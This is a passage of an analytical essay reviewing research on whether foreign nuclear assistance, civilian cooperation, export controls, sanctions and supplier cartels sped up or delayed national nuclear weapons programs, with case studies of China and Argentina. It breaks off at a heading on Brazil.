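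The comparison of completion times is much weaker. Montgomery's quick, unaided programs include those of the Soviet Union, Britain and France, but the reviewer objects that these drew on the wartime Allied project through espionage or direct participation. Wellerstein makes a similar point about Kroenig, who does not count Britain as a recipient of assistance, although the Americans broadly accepted that its work on the Manhattan Project would lead to a British bomb. Both scholars thus define unaided programs rather broadly.

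Kroenig can also reply that average times among successful states leave out every program that failed. If ten states try without aid and only the best two finish, in six years each, the average makes unaided programs look fast. A hazard model also counts the other eight. States that finish quickly on their own also tend to be rich and industrialized, so they have less need for help. Montgomery himself writes that the states seeking help are often the ones least able to use it. They would probably have been slow without it, too. The political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes the failures of later programs mainly to political interference and bad management, according to a roundtable published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars. A badly managed program may well seek foreign help, and an observer could then easily blame that help for the delay.

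In 2010 Montgomery told Geoff Koch, for the magazine profile *Weapons grade*, that many of the countries that tried and failed, such as Libya and Iraq, "had a lot of assistance." That is good evidence that a program can waste assistance, but not that Libya would have done better alone, which is hard to believe. Montgomery's and Kroenig's findings are compatible if assistance helps capable programs a great deal and weak ones very little. Kroenig's model cannot show such a difference because it applies one hazard ratio to all twelve recipients.

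### Withholding help and obstructing a program

Even if help speeds up a capable program, denial need not slow one down by the same amount. In the earlier example, the material takes ten years and the weapon design four, so a state without help needs ten years to build a bomb. If a supplier builds the enrichment plant and the material is ready in three years, the bomb takes four, because the design is now the slower task. If suppliers refuse to build the plant and also block the parts that the state needs to build its own, the bomb might take thirteen. Kroenig's study compares something like the four-year case with the ten-year case. Most export controls on dual-use items are meant to lengthen the program from ten years to thirteen, and his study did not measure those items.

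His results therefore mainly concern refusals to provide complete plants, their key components, fissile material or weapon designs. Even such a refusal keeps the program at ten years only if every other capable supplier also refuses. Israel turned to France when the United States refused, and Pakistan got help from China after France withdrew.

The states that suppliers refuse may also differ from those they help. Kroenig's ratio comes from states that a supplier thought worth arming. A state that no supplier would help might have gained less from the same plant, and denying it the plant would then have caused less delay.

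A supplier that refuses all contact avoids helping a nuclear program but has to guess how far along it is. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model in which technical help speeds up a program but also shows the donor how competent the recipient's scientists are. The donor can use this knowledge to judge what else to offer in return for restraint, and in some cases the knowledge is worth more to the donor than the bargaining power it gives up.

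## Does civilian nuclear cooperation raise the risk?

Most nuclear trade is civilian nuclear cooperation, meaning transfers of nuclear technology, material or training for declared peaceful use, such as a research reactor, a fuel contract or a fellowship for a young physicist. It doesn't include enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or weapon designs. The United States began promoting such help in the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace program. If civilian help also brings countries closer to a bomb, suppliers who want to delay weapons programs would have to refuse far more than they do now. But a supplier that refuses everything gives up the leverage of being able to cut off reactors and fuel.

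### Agreements and temptation

Fuhrmann (2009) concluded in *Spreading Temptation* that civilian nuclear help makes the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that states that received help were more likely both to start a weapons program and to get a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat.

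He argues that civilian help lowers the expected cost of a weapons program. A government that already employs nuclear engineers and runs a reactor can move some of those people into weapons work, while one without engineers must first train some. The same reasoning explains why threats matter, since a threat makes a bomb worth more. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapons program would cost a government 12 units, or 8 if it already has trained people, and that a bomb would be worth 6 units to it in quiet times and 10 under threat. The government would start a program only if it had trained people and faced a threat.

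Fuhrmann argued that even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raises the risk. In his view, no assistance is "proliferation-proof", and the major suppliers should reconsider how readily they provide it. He supported the statistics with short histories of India and Pakistan. Both countries received civilian help and had dangerous enemies, so they fit his theory well, but these cases cannot show what either country would have done without the help.

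Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues debated Fuhrmann's article with him in *Correspondence* (2010), published in the same journal, *International Security*. Kroenig's result for sensitive nuclear assistance is compatible with Fuhrmann's, since a training course could bring a country slightly closer to a bomb and a plant that makes fissile material could bring it much closer.

Other researchers examined narrower kinds of help. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reviews their work in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation since 1972 and linked help with the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, to a higher risk of proliferation. That finding is not a reason to stop the agency's projects in medicine and farming.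 Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) sorted agreements by type and found that those related to nuclear power were associated with a higher chance of countries seeking weapons.

### Counting reactors instead of agreements

Miller asked whether countries that actually build power reactors are more likely to seek or get the bomb. His data on the start of weapons programs begin in 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and end in 2000. He left out research reactors because many countries with one never develop nuclear power.

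| What happened | Countries with a nuclear energy program | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Started a weapons program in a given year (counting only operating reactors) | 0.17% (1 start in 592 country-years) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
| Started a weapons program in a given year (also counting reactors under construction) | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |
| Acquired a weapon, having sought one | 44% (4 of 9) | 37.5% (3 of 8) |

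The evidence is thin, because Miller's percentages imply only fifteen starts. Counting reactors under construction moves three of them into the column for countries with energy programs. That changes the risk for those countries from slightly lower than for other countries to about two and a half times as high. Even this difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in ten.

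Industrial countries are more likely to build reactors and also better able to build bombs. To allow for this, Miller ran nine regressions, combining three measures of an energy program with three sets of control variables. Seven of the nine estimates were negative, and none was statistically significant. With controls for income and industry, countries that had a reactor operating or under construction had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons program in a given year. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds about sevenfold in the same model. Miller did not control for cooperation agreements or sensitive nuclear assistance, because a power program might lead to weapons through them, and controlling for them could hide part of its effect.

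Because so few weapons programs were started, a statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that reactors have no effect. Miller accepts that his tests have limited power, but argues that a strong link should have produced large positive estimates, and most of his were small and negative. This is a good argument against the claim that power programs commonly lead to bombs, but it does not rule out a modest increase in risk, such as the 40 percent he estimated in one model.

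The acquisition rates are even more sensitive to how cases are classified. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy program because a consortium started building a power reactor there in 2002 but stopped the next year, before the country's first nuclear test. Counting it as having one would make the rates 50 percent with an energy program and about 29 percent without. Bleek's list of weapons programs reverses the order, giving 50 percent with and 60 percent without, if North Korea is still counted as having no energy program.

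### Scrutiny and dependence

Miller argues that a nuclear energy program makes it technically easier but politically harder to build a bomb. Foreign contracts, visible reactors and safeguards give intelligence agencies something to watch. He tested this on sixty declassified American assessments of fifteen countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons program in 14.8 percent of the assessments of countries with energy programs and 51.5 percent of the assessments of countries without them.

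They were not much more accurate about countries with reactors, though. They overestimated the weapons program in 48.1 percent of those assessments, compared with 15.2 percent for countries without reactors, so most of the difference is a shift from underestimating programs to overestimating them. The declassified documents may also be an unrepresentative sample. Still, a government that overestimates a program is more likely to act against it than one that has missed it. The United States had sanctions in place in 29 percent of the years in which countries with energy programs were seeking weapons, compared with 8.9 percent for countries without energy programs.

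Power programs also need fuel. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programs, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type, and eleven of those belonged to the NSG. A country that relied on imported fuel could lose part of its electricity supply if suppliers caught it seeking a bomb.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each scholar measures civilian help. Miller lists twenty-four countries that signed power-related agreements in Fuhrmann's data but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) sought nuclear weapons at some point, according to the list Miller uses. Fuhrmann's measure counts these countries as having received civilian help once they signed, while Miller's counts them as having no energy program. There are only seventeen weapons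 programs since 1954 to study, so classifying five of them differently could easily reverse a result.

The two measures may also reflect different amounts of leverage. Losing a training course does a government little harm, whereas losing the fuel for its power stations could damage the whole economy. Miller therefore expects political pressure to restrain countries with energy programs much more than those with only an agreement or some IAEA aid. If he is right, small amounts of help might be riskier than a full power program, because the recipient gains some skill without becoming dependent.

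Governments may also seek civilian help because they already want a bomb. Sweden set up its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s explicitly to help lay the foundation for nuclear weapons. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after their weapons programs had started. Researchers can exclude help that arrived after a weapons program began, but a government may have wanted a bomb for years before its program formally started.

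Suppliers' choices may also bias the results. In a separate article, Fuhrmann found that states provide civilian nuclear help to strengthen allies, to court their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. As in Kroenig's study, recipients with powerful enemies could make the help look riskier than it is, while allies with a nuclear-armed protector could make it look safer.

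Suppliers also tightened the conditions on civilian help during the half-century that Fuhrmann studied. From 1978, the United States required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the NSG adopted the same rule in 1992. A reactor deal from the 1950s therefore gave suppliers much less control than one from the 1990s, so civilian help may have been riskier in the early decades. Miller also found no significant link when he looked only at the years after 1968, so his result does not depend on those decades.

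### Help with conditions

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that researchers have paid more attention to the dangers of nuclear assistance than to its use as an incentive. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on the recipient joining nonproliferation agreements, chiefly the NPT. Gibbons studied how governments decided whether to join and concluded that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade them. Governments that joined would face greater consequences if they later decided to build weapons.

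Signing the NPT does not guarantee that a country will forgo a weapons program. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons while they were members, and the governments easiest to persuade to sign may have been those least interested in a bomb. Even so, Gibbons's conclusion is compatible with Fuhrmann's, because civilian help could raise the risk in a few threatened countries while its conditions restrained many others.

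Taiwan is one of the clearer examples of supplier leverage. It imported over 80 percent of its energy, mostly oil, and planned to replace much of it with nuclear power that ran on American fuel. At a 1977 meeting on American demands about the nuclear program, most officials said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity. Canada similarly threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons programs in the late 1970s. Miller acknowledges that they also feared losing American protection and aid, so the threat to nuclear supplies was only part of the reason.

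Sweden became dependent more gradually. It had considered making weapons plutonium in its power reactors, but they used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963, Swedish officials had decided that light-water reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept the price of that uranium low to encourage such choices, and the fuel came with American inspections. Selling Sweden the fuel made a Swedish bomb harder to build, much as a refusal might have done, although Sweden had other reasons to stop too.

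Such leverage fails if the supplier will not use it or the recipient expects no reward for complying. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign policy goals seemed more important. South Africa's leaders believed sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up their weapons program. Competition can also weaken a supplier's position. By 2017, American companies had won export sales for only four of the sixty reactors under construction worldwide.

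Fuhrmann's findings suggest that suppliers should offer less civilian help, while Brown and Kaplow's suggest that they should be especially careful with the fuel cycle. Miller instead wants the United States to sell more reactors and fuel, because sales give it leverage. He also wants it to use quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to prevent the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. He notes that in the 1970s Washington at least partly succeeded in stopping exports of such technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in tightening the safeguards on them.

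The American "gold standard" is a stricter version of conditional supply, under which a buyer formally gives up enrichment and reprocessing, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary (2012) found that American efforts to limit these technologies had hardly been "steadfast", and thought that holding to the gold standard might help. Miller would drop the demand, because buyers can go to Russia instead. The better policy probably depends on the buyer, since a newcomer with no nuclear industry has more to gain from an American reactor deal, and less to give up, than a country that already has its own plants and engineers.

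Even a successful bargain can delay the bomb or bring it forward, because the trained people and reactors remain if the government later changes its mind. Suppose that conditional help postpones the start of a weapons program by ten years but shortens the work from fifteen years to ten. The government gets the bomb five years later than it would without help. If the conditions postpone the start by only three years, it gets the bomb two years earlier. Suppliers can reduce this risk by providing reactors and fuel but withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants, so the government must develop the slowest part of a weapons program itself.

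## Why programs begun after 1970 took longer

Nuclear weapons programs that began after 1970 took longer than earlier ones and failed more often, although much of the science had become public by then. Export controls spread over the same period and may be the reason. But the United States also began to threaten sanctions, and most of the governments seeking a bomb were now in developing countries.

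In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans counted seventeen states that launched a dedicated weapons program. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, after about seventeen years on average, six gave up, and Iran's program was unfinished. Hymans measures from the government's decision to pursue the bomb to the first successful test, or to the first usable weapons if the state did not test. For failures, he measures to the point when the government abandoned the goal.

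| State | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Success | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Success | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | Success | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Success | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Success | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Success | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Success | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Success | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Success | 5 |
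| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Success | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Unfinished | 26 so far |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

The longer average for programs begun after 1970 depends on very few cases. South Africa was faster than the average early program, and without North Korea the late average falls to 11.5 years. Hymans also chose the later of the possible finishing dates. He dates North Korea's bomb to its 2009 test, because he considers the 2006 test a failure, and Pakistan's to 1990. Using 2006 for North Korea and 1986 for Pakistan (Koch's date for a bomb that an aircraft could carry), the late average is fifteen years, still about twice the early average.

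The strength of the evidence that later programs succeeded less often depends on which programs are counted. Leaving out Iran, ten of the sixteen programs on Hymans's list succeeded, including all seven early ones. If the starting date made no difference, the chance that all seven would be among the ten successes is about 1 percent. Hymans leaves out Nazi Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan, which he thinks only explored the idea. Counting the first three as early failures and Taiwan as a late one gives seven successes in ten early programs and three in ten late ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 9 percent of the time. Hymans notes that other scholars' lists show the same trend.

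Abandoned programs were also not necessarily slow. South Korea, Iraq and Syria all stopped within nine years, the time China needed to succeed, so outside pressure or force may have ended programs that would eventually have worked. Hymans (2012) answers in *Botching the Bomb* that of the six countries that gave up, only Iraq had made much progress by then.

### Competition among suppliers

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe attributes the slowdown to the great powers. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she argues that when sellers compete, buyers can play them off against each other to get better technology, lower prices and weaker safeguards. The great powers want to prevent this, but they can organize the sellers into a cartel only when their own rivalry is mild. On her account, the United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to each other to do so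 before the mid-1970s. They then created the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which the United States strengthened after the Cold War.

India, for example, benefited from the earlier competition among suppliers. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear program, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the Americans were arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told Washington what the Soviets might offer. They took a similar approach with Britain, France and Canada. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test with a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology.

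Gheorghe's count of new nuclear-armed states is consistent with her theory but does not distinguish it from others. Seven states acquired weapons from 1945 to 1974, or one every 4.3 years, and two did so from 1975 to 1990, or one every eight years. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa disarmed, for no net gain. With only three periods to compare, any other constraint on proliferation that grew steadily stronger after the 1960s would fit these numbers. The first period also includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had little need for a competitive export market to build their weapons.

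Her case studies are better evidence, because they trace what happened to particular purchases. South Korea began looking for a way to build a bomb in 1969, when President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defense. It asked Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. The United States first offered South Korea a reprocessing center shared by several countries as an alternative to the French plant. South Korea saw a chance to play the two offers against each other, so the Americans turned to the sellers. They pressed France hard, and it agreed to withdraw if someone compensated it. They also persuaded Canada to make its reactors conditional on South Korea dropping the French plant, and threatened to cut off money for the reactors that South Korea had already bought from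 the United States.

Seoul began to back down in January 1976. South Korean scientists later experimented with enrichment, but their laboratory could not make enough material for a bomb, and President Chun Doo-hwan ended the effort by 1981. This is strong evidence that withholding a plant can stop a program, but weaker evidence for the NSG, which adopted its guidelines only that January. Seoul backed down mostly because the United States had put pressure on two sellers and on South Korea, which depended heavily on the United States.

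Romania wanted to become what Gheorghe calls a "hedger", a state that could build a weapon at short notice. In 1967 its prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania was not planning to build nuclear weapons because it could not, adding, "If it could, it probably would." The Soviet Union offered a power reactor on condition that Romania return the used fuel, which would have prevented Romania from keeping the plutonium. Romania looked for easier terms in the West. Canada's offer of power reactors was so generous that the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" Canada won a contract for five reactors.

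Romania also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers where technicians can recover plutonium from used fuel. It negotiated with the Americans, then bought them from a French company in 1978 at a much lower price and with less intrusive inspections. France belonged to the NSG, which published its guidelines that year. Romanian scientists used the hot cells to extract plutonium in 1985, eighteen years after their government drew up its plans.

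After the French purchase, Romania stopped buying nuclear technology from the West, mainly because its leaders feared having to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. In 1989 a revolution overthrew its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the new government chose a purely civilian program. Gheorghe argues that Romania could hardly have continued anyway. Its research reactors had no fresh fuel, the Canadian reactors were still unfinished, and it needed foreign help to turn the hot cells into a full reprocessing plant. That may be true, but the new government had also lost interest in the project, and it is impossible to tell from this case which reason mattered more.

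Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) argues that supply-side controls also had secondary effects on weapons programs. In Romania, one such effect may have been a delay that left the work unfinished when the government that wanted it fell. If so, controls contributed to the outcome even though they did not make a bomb impossible.

### The NSG's missing years

Gheorghe calls the NSG of the late Cold War "highly effective", but Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, used British archives to show that the full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. The gaps in inspections and dual-use items described earlier therefore stayed open, and members had no agreed way to share information about programs under way.

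France was the main obstacle because it had not joined the NPT and refused to make inspections of all a buyer's facilities a condition of sale. President Carter's administration cared most about reprocessing, which it moved to a separate international study. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the inspection issue "into the long grass". France then opposed further meetings because it expected developing countries to complain that the suppliers were ganging up on them.

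Export controls lagged behind Pakistan's purchases. In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many industrial uses that can also run centrifuges. Two years later, when Pakistan already had working centrifuges, British officials were still deciding to control inverter exports and preparing to ask eleven other governments to do the same. Five of those countries were known to make inverters, and the other six might have been able to. Stewart finds that controls of this kind remained slow and uneven through the 1980s.

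Britain avoided raising the matter in the NSG partly because it did not want the Soviet Union to exploit the dispute with Pakistan. This fits poorly with Gheorghe's theory, which depends on the superpowers cooperating in this period.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gheorghe counts sales of whole facilities but not parts. A government can follow a published guideline against selling reprocessing plants whether or not the NSG meets. Controlling thousands of ordinary industrial parts takes regular lists, warnings and consultations, which the group did not have. The restraint on complete plants may therefore have worked fairly well while the trade in parts stayed open.

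Suppliers did not always show that restraint. Seven of the twelve recipients on Kroenig's list first got sensitive nuclear assistance in 1976 or later, three of them from countries that took part in the NSG: Iraq from Italy, Brazil from Germany and Egypt from France. But Gheorghe's data show that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, so the NSG's guidelines or the pressure behind them probably prevented some deals.

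Bilateral pressure filled part of the gap. It worked best against large contracts, since a reprocessing plant has few possible sellers and is hard to hide. American pressure helped persuade France to drop its sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. A 1978 American rule also required inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, which gave Romania's leaders reason to fear such terms well before the NSG adopted them. But when Washington approached other governments about Pakistan, it concentrated on reprocessing, and Pakistan was by then enriching uranium.

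### Sanctions and the states that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions have worked mostly by deterring states from starting weapons programs. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law. Governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection then had a good reason not to start. Those that started anyway had less to lose, so sanctions rarely stopped them. The policy therefore looks like a failure if one considers only the states under sanctions.

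Thirteen of Hymans's seventeen programs began between 1942 and 1978, or about one every three years. Only four began from 1979 to 2010, one every eight years, in North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria. None of the four relied on the United States the way South Korea did. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary from the Washington research institute CNAS, argues that a threat deters a government only if that government believes restraint will spare it. An American ally could probably believe that more easily than Iran could.

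Other explanations fit the same dates. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) were largely persuaded that sanctions had worked, but one contributor, Julia Macdonald, pointed out that the NSG appeared at the same time and that its effect is difficult to separate from that of sanctions. Another, Andrew Coe, thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union. In his view, the superpowers cooperated to stop everyone from building bombs because, if Washington had let its friends build them, Moscow would have let its own friends do so too, and both would have lost influence.

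Sanctions explain the fall in new programs better than they explain the slow pace of existing ones. Five of the ten late programs began between 1970 and 1974, before the threat of sanctions was credible, and by Miller's own account sanctions did little to halt programs already under way.

Sanctions may have raised the average duration indirectly. Suppose ten governments want a bomb, and five could build one in eight years and five in twenty. If sanctions deter the five fast ones from trying, the average time rises from fourteen years to twenty, even though no program has been delayed. Something like this may have happened after 1978, since an industrial country under American protection had more to lose than an isolated dictatorship and was probably better at engineering. To that extent, the slowdown is evidence that deterrence worked, but not evidence about whether denying technology to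 programs delayed them.

### Weaker states or worse management

The first four nuclear powers were among the leading industrial and scientific countries of their time, while most programs after the mid-1960s were in developing countries. Kroenig's finding that industrial capacity mattered far more than foreign help suggests that these countries would have been slower even with open markets.

A lack of money does not seem to have been the main problem. Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that the states that failed were, on average, richer per person when they started than the states that succeeded. Oil money in Iraq and Libya helps explain this, but a state can buy equipment much faster than it can train engineers. Most latecomers had also run a research reactor for years before deciding to build a bomb, unlike the Americans in 1942.

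Hymans argues that later programs took longer because of how governments treated their scientists. Building a bomb takes years of careful cooperation among thousands of skilled people, who work best when they control their own technical decisions. Strong civil services resist politicians who interfere, but in states built around one ruler, officials expect interference and scientists learn to promise what the ruler wants to hear. The more a ruler wants the bomb, the more damage he is likely to do. Hymans's standard example is Iraq, where officials set the centrifuge team impossible deadlines.

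China, an apparent counterexample, tested a bomb after nine years even though it was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao Zedong. Hymans attributes this to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise ahead of political loyalty. The test came in 1964, three years ahead of the original target. On the original schedule, the project would have been unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966. The Cultural Revolution sent many top scientists to work on farms and badly hurt China's nuclear submarine project. The timing supports Hymans, but it also means that if the bomb project had been slightly slower, China would now appear in his table as a probable failure.

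The theory is hard to test because, as Hymans concedes, nobody can measure the quality of state institutions precisely. A historian who knows that a program failed will find plenty of bad management in it, but successful programs had some bad management too.

Hymans attributes only part of the slowdown to export controls, because it began at least twenty years before controls became strong in the 1990s. Grouping programs by when they started weakens this argument, since a program that started in 1972 could have lost most of its time in the 1980s. The relevant controls are those in force while the engineers were working. Stewart's evidence suggests that controls in those years were weak for parts and stronger for whole plants, so denial could have slowed a program that had planned to buy a plant.

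Bad management and export denial can also make each other worse. A well-run team that cannot buy a part may redesign the machine or plan around the gap, while a frightened team may hide the problem until the deadline passes. Hymans himself writes that Iraq's program came to depend on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers", a dependence that would have mattered less if Iraq could have bought openly.

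The late successes took almost ten years longer, on average, than the early ones. In the project model described earlier, an opponent that held up as many as four tasks delayed the project by only about two years. If denial delayed each late program by that much, other causes would have to account for the remaining eight years. But the model assumes that the builder always constructs its own enrichment plant. A government that had expected to buy a finished plant could lose far more than two years when the seller withdrew, and South Korea, Pakistan and Romania had all tried to buy reprocessing technology first.

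## Switching to another technical route

After France pulled out of Pakistan's reprocessing plant in 1978, Pakistan made its first bomb material by enriching uranium instead. This is route substitution, which means switching to another technical path when suppliers deny the preferred one.

When a supplier refuses an item, the program's managers have to guess how long it would take to get it elsewhere and compare that with the alternatives. Suppose a plant is two years from completion when a supplier refuses a part, and the managers expect to spend four years finding it elsewhere. The plant would then take six years to finish. If another route takes five years from the start, switching would be faster and would cut the delay from four years to three. The years already spent on the first plant matter only if its buildings or staff can be used for the second route. The new route may also cost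 more or produce less.

### Four kinds of substitution

| Kind of substitution | What the program must replace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another fissile material | Nearly all the production plants | China put uranium ahead of plutonium in 1960 |
| Another enrichment method | The enrichment plant, but not the mines or most of the uranium chemistry | Brazil accepted an experimental method when it could not buy centrifuges |
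| Home manufacture of the refused item | That item, and the workshop to make it | China made its own uranium gas |
| A less controlled grade of the same item | Nothing, if the program can tolerate worse performance | Argentina ran a research reactor on partly used fuel |

A smaller technical change is not necessarily quicker than a larger one. A program that insists on making a difficult part domestically may wait longer than one that switches to a method that doesn't need the part. In the 1980s, Iraq switched its enrichment method to electromagnetic separation, an older technology, because the machines looked easier to build than centrifuges.

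Programs can use less controlled grades because control lists must set a threshold, and ordinary industry needs the goods just below it. The buyer usually gets more breakdowns or lower output as a result. Missile programs have made similar compromises. The Argentine example is mild because the fuel came from one of the country's own older reactors.

### China after the Soviet withdrawal

China had expected Soviet help with almost every step. In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to supply a gaseous diffusion plant, and in 1957 it promised a model atomic bomb with blueprints. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, describes how this help ended after construction of the enrichment plant began at Lanzhou in spring 1958. In June 1959 Moscow refused to hand over the model bomb. A year later it refused to share the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that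 an enrichment plant processes, and in August 1960 it withdrew the last of its experts.

The Chinese expected the Soviet engineers to leave, so in late 1959 they sped up work at the Lanzhou enrichment plant to learn as much as possible from them first. They installed the first group of diffusion machines that December. The plutonium reactor was much further behind, because its construction had started only in March 1959. China suspended the reactor and made Lanzhou its top priority. This reversed the 1956 plan, which had put plutonium first because an enrichment plant would need so much money and electricity.

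Chemists near Beijing meanwhile developed a simplified way to make uranium hexafluoride. Their test line produced its first few kilograms in October 1960, four months after the Soviet refusal, and the pilot facility had made 18.5 tons by October 1963. The first machines at Lanzhou did not start up until April 1963, so the refusal probably delayed China little, if at all.

Withholding the model bomb probably caused little delay as well. Chinese weapon scientists began exploring bomb science in early 1960, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Lanzhou first produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested a bomb that October. Even with the model, the designers could hardly have tested a bomb before Lanzhou produced that uranium.

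The loss of Soviet engineers and equipment did more damage. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that only nine of thirty promised industrial projects were complete by September 1960. Nine projects shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials, and Chinese engineers often had to restart others from the beginning.

When Soviet leaders withheld the model bomb in June 1959, they wrote to Beijing that China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material anyway. That estimate gives a rough baseline of mid-1961, about two and a half years before China actually produced the material. But they said "at least" two years, so the baseline could be later and the delay shorter. Moscow also had a motive to make the material sound far off, since that made the model bomb seem less urgent. And China was going through a famine, which would have slowed the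 work even with Soviet engineers on site.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the break put the program on a successful path that would have been unlikely if China had kept relying on the Soviet Union. He makes the point only in passing, but Shen and Xia's account offers some support for it. Soviet lecturers had orders not to go beyond a 1951 bomb design, and one missile expert's commander told him not to answer Chinese questions at all. By the end of the 1950s, Khrushchev's attitude to China mastering the technology was "the later the better", unless relations improved.

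Shen and Xia nevertheless conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet agreements. The Soviet Union had sent 233 experts to help design and build China's nuclear industry, and about 260 Chinese had trained in nuclear engineering and design. *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019) also questions the official Chinese history, which credits the bomb to "single-handed efforts".

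Hecker may be right if, without a break, the Soviets would have given only limited, reluctant help for several more years. But China would almost certainly have had its bomb sooner if help had continued on the scale of 1958. Self-reliance also worked as well as it did because China started with a partly built Soviet plant. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision on the model bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the program and left Moscow without leverage.

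### Argentina's answer to a fuel cutoff

In 1978 the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors, mainly because Argentina would not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. On 18 November 1983, Carlos Castro Madero, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission, announced that the country could enrich uranium itself. He presented the project as a response to the American cutoff.

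INVAP, the company that did the work, began experiments in 1978 and chose gaseous diffusion, the method the Americans had used in the 1940s and the Chinese at Lanzhou. It built a small pilot plant and then a larger one at Pilcaniyeu, in the south. The CIA's *Argentina* (1985) reports that the pilot plant used equipment and materials from several West European companies, so President Reynaldo Bignone was exaggerating when he wrote, in a letter held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, that Argentina had succeeded "without any external assistance". American suppliers had refused to sell the fuel, but companies in other countries sold Argentina what it needed to replace it.

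Argentina planned to make 500 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 20 percent, starting in 1985 or 1986. CIA analysts thought this very optimistic. They believed Argentina had shown that the method could work but expected leaks and broken parts to delay full operation until 1987 or 1988. Money was also short. Argentina's reprocessing plant, which it had hoped to finish in 1982, was then unlikely to open before late 1988. A Swiss firm had stopped work on a heavy-water plant because Argentina was not paying. The Pilcaniyeu plant ran until 1989 and then stood idle for about two decades, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation*.

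The CIA had no evidence that Argentina meant to build a bomb, so it is hard to say that any of this delayed one. The cutoff may even have brought Argentina closer to being able to build one. Before 1978 Argentina imported enriched uranium for reactors that were mostly under inspection, and by 1983 it had an enrichment plant that inspectors had no right to monitor. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) warned that a country able to enrich uranium to 20 percent has overcome most of the technical obstacles to producing weapons-grade material.

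But the cutoff was probably not the only reason for the plant. According to the same memo, Argentina had for many years wanted a complete fuel cycle outside inspections. It also needed only modest amounts of fuel, and the Soviet Union was willing to sell it some. A government that only wanted to keep its research reactors running would hardly have needed to spend five years building a secret enrichment plant.

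### Brazil's two enrichment programs

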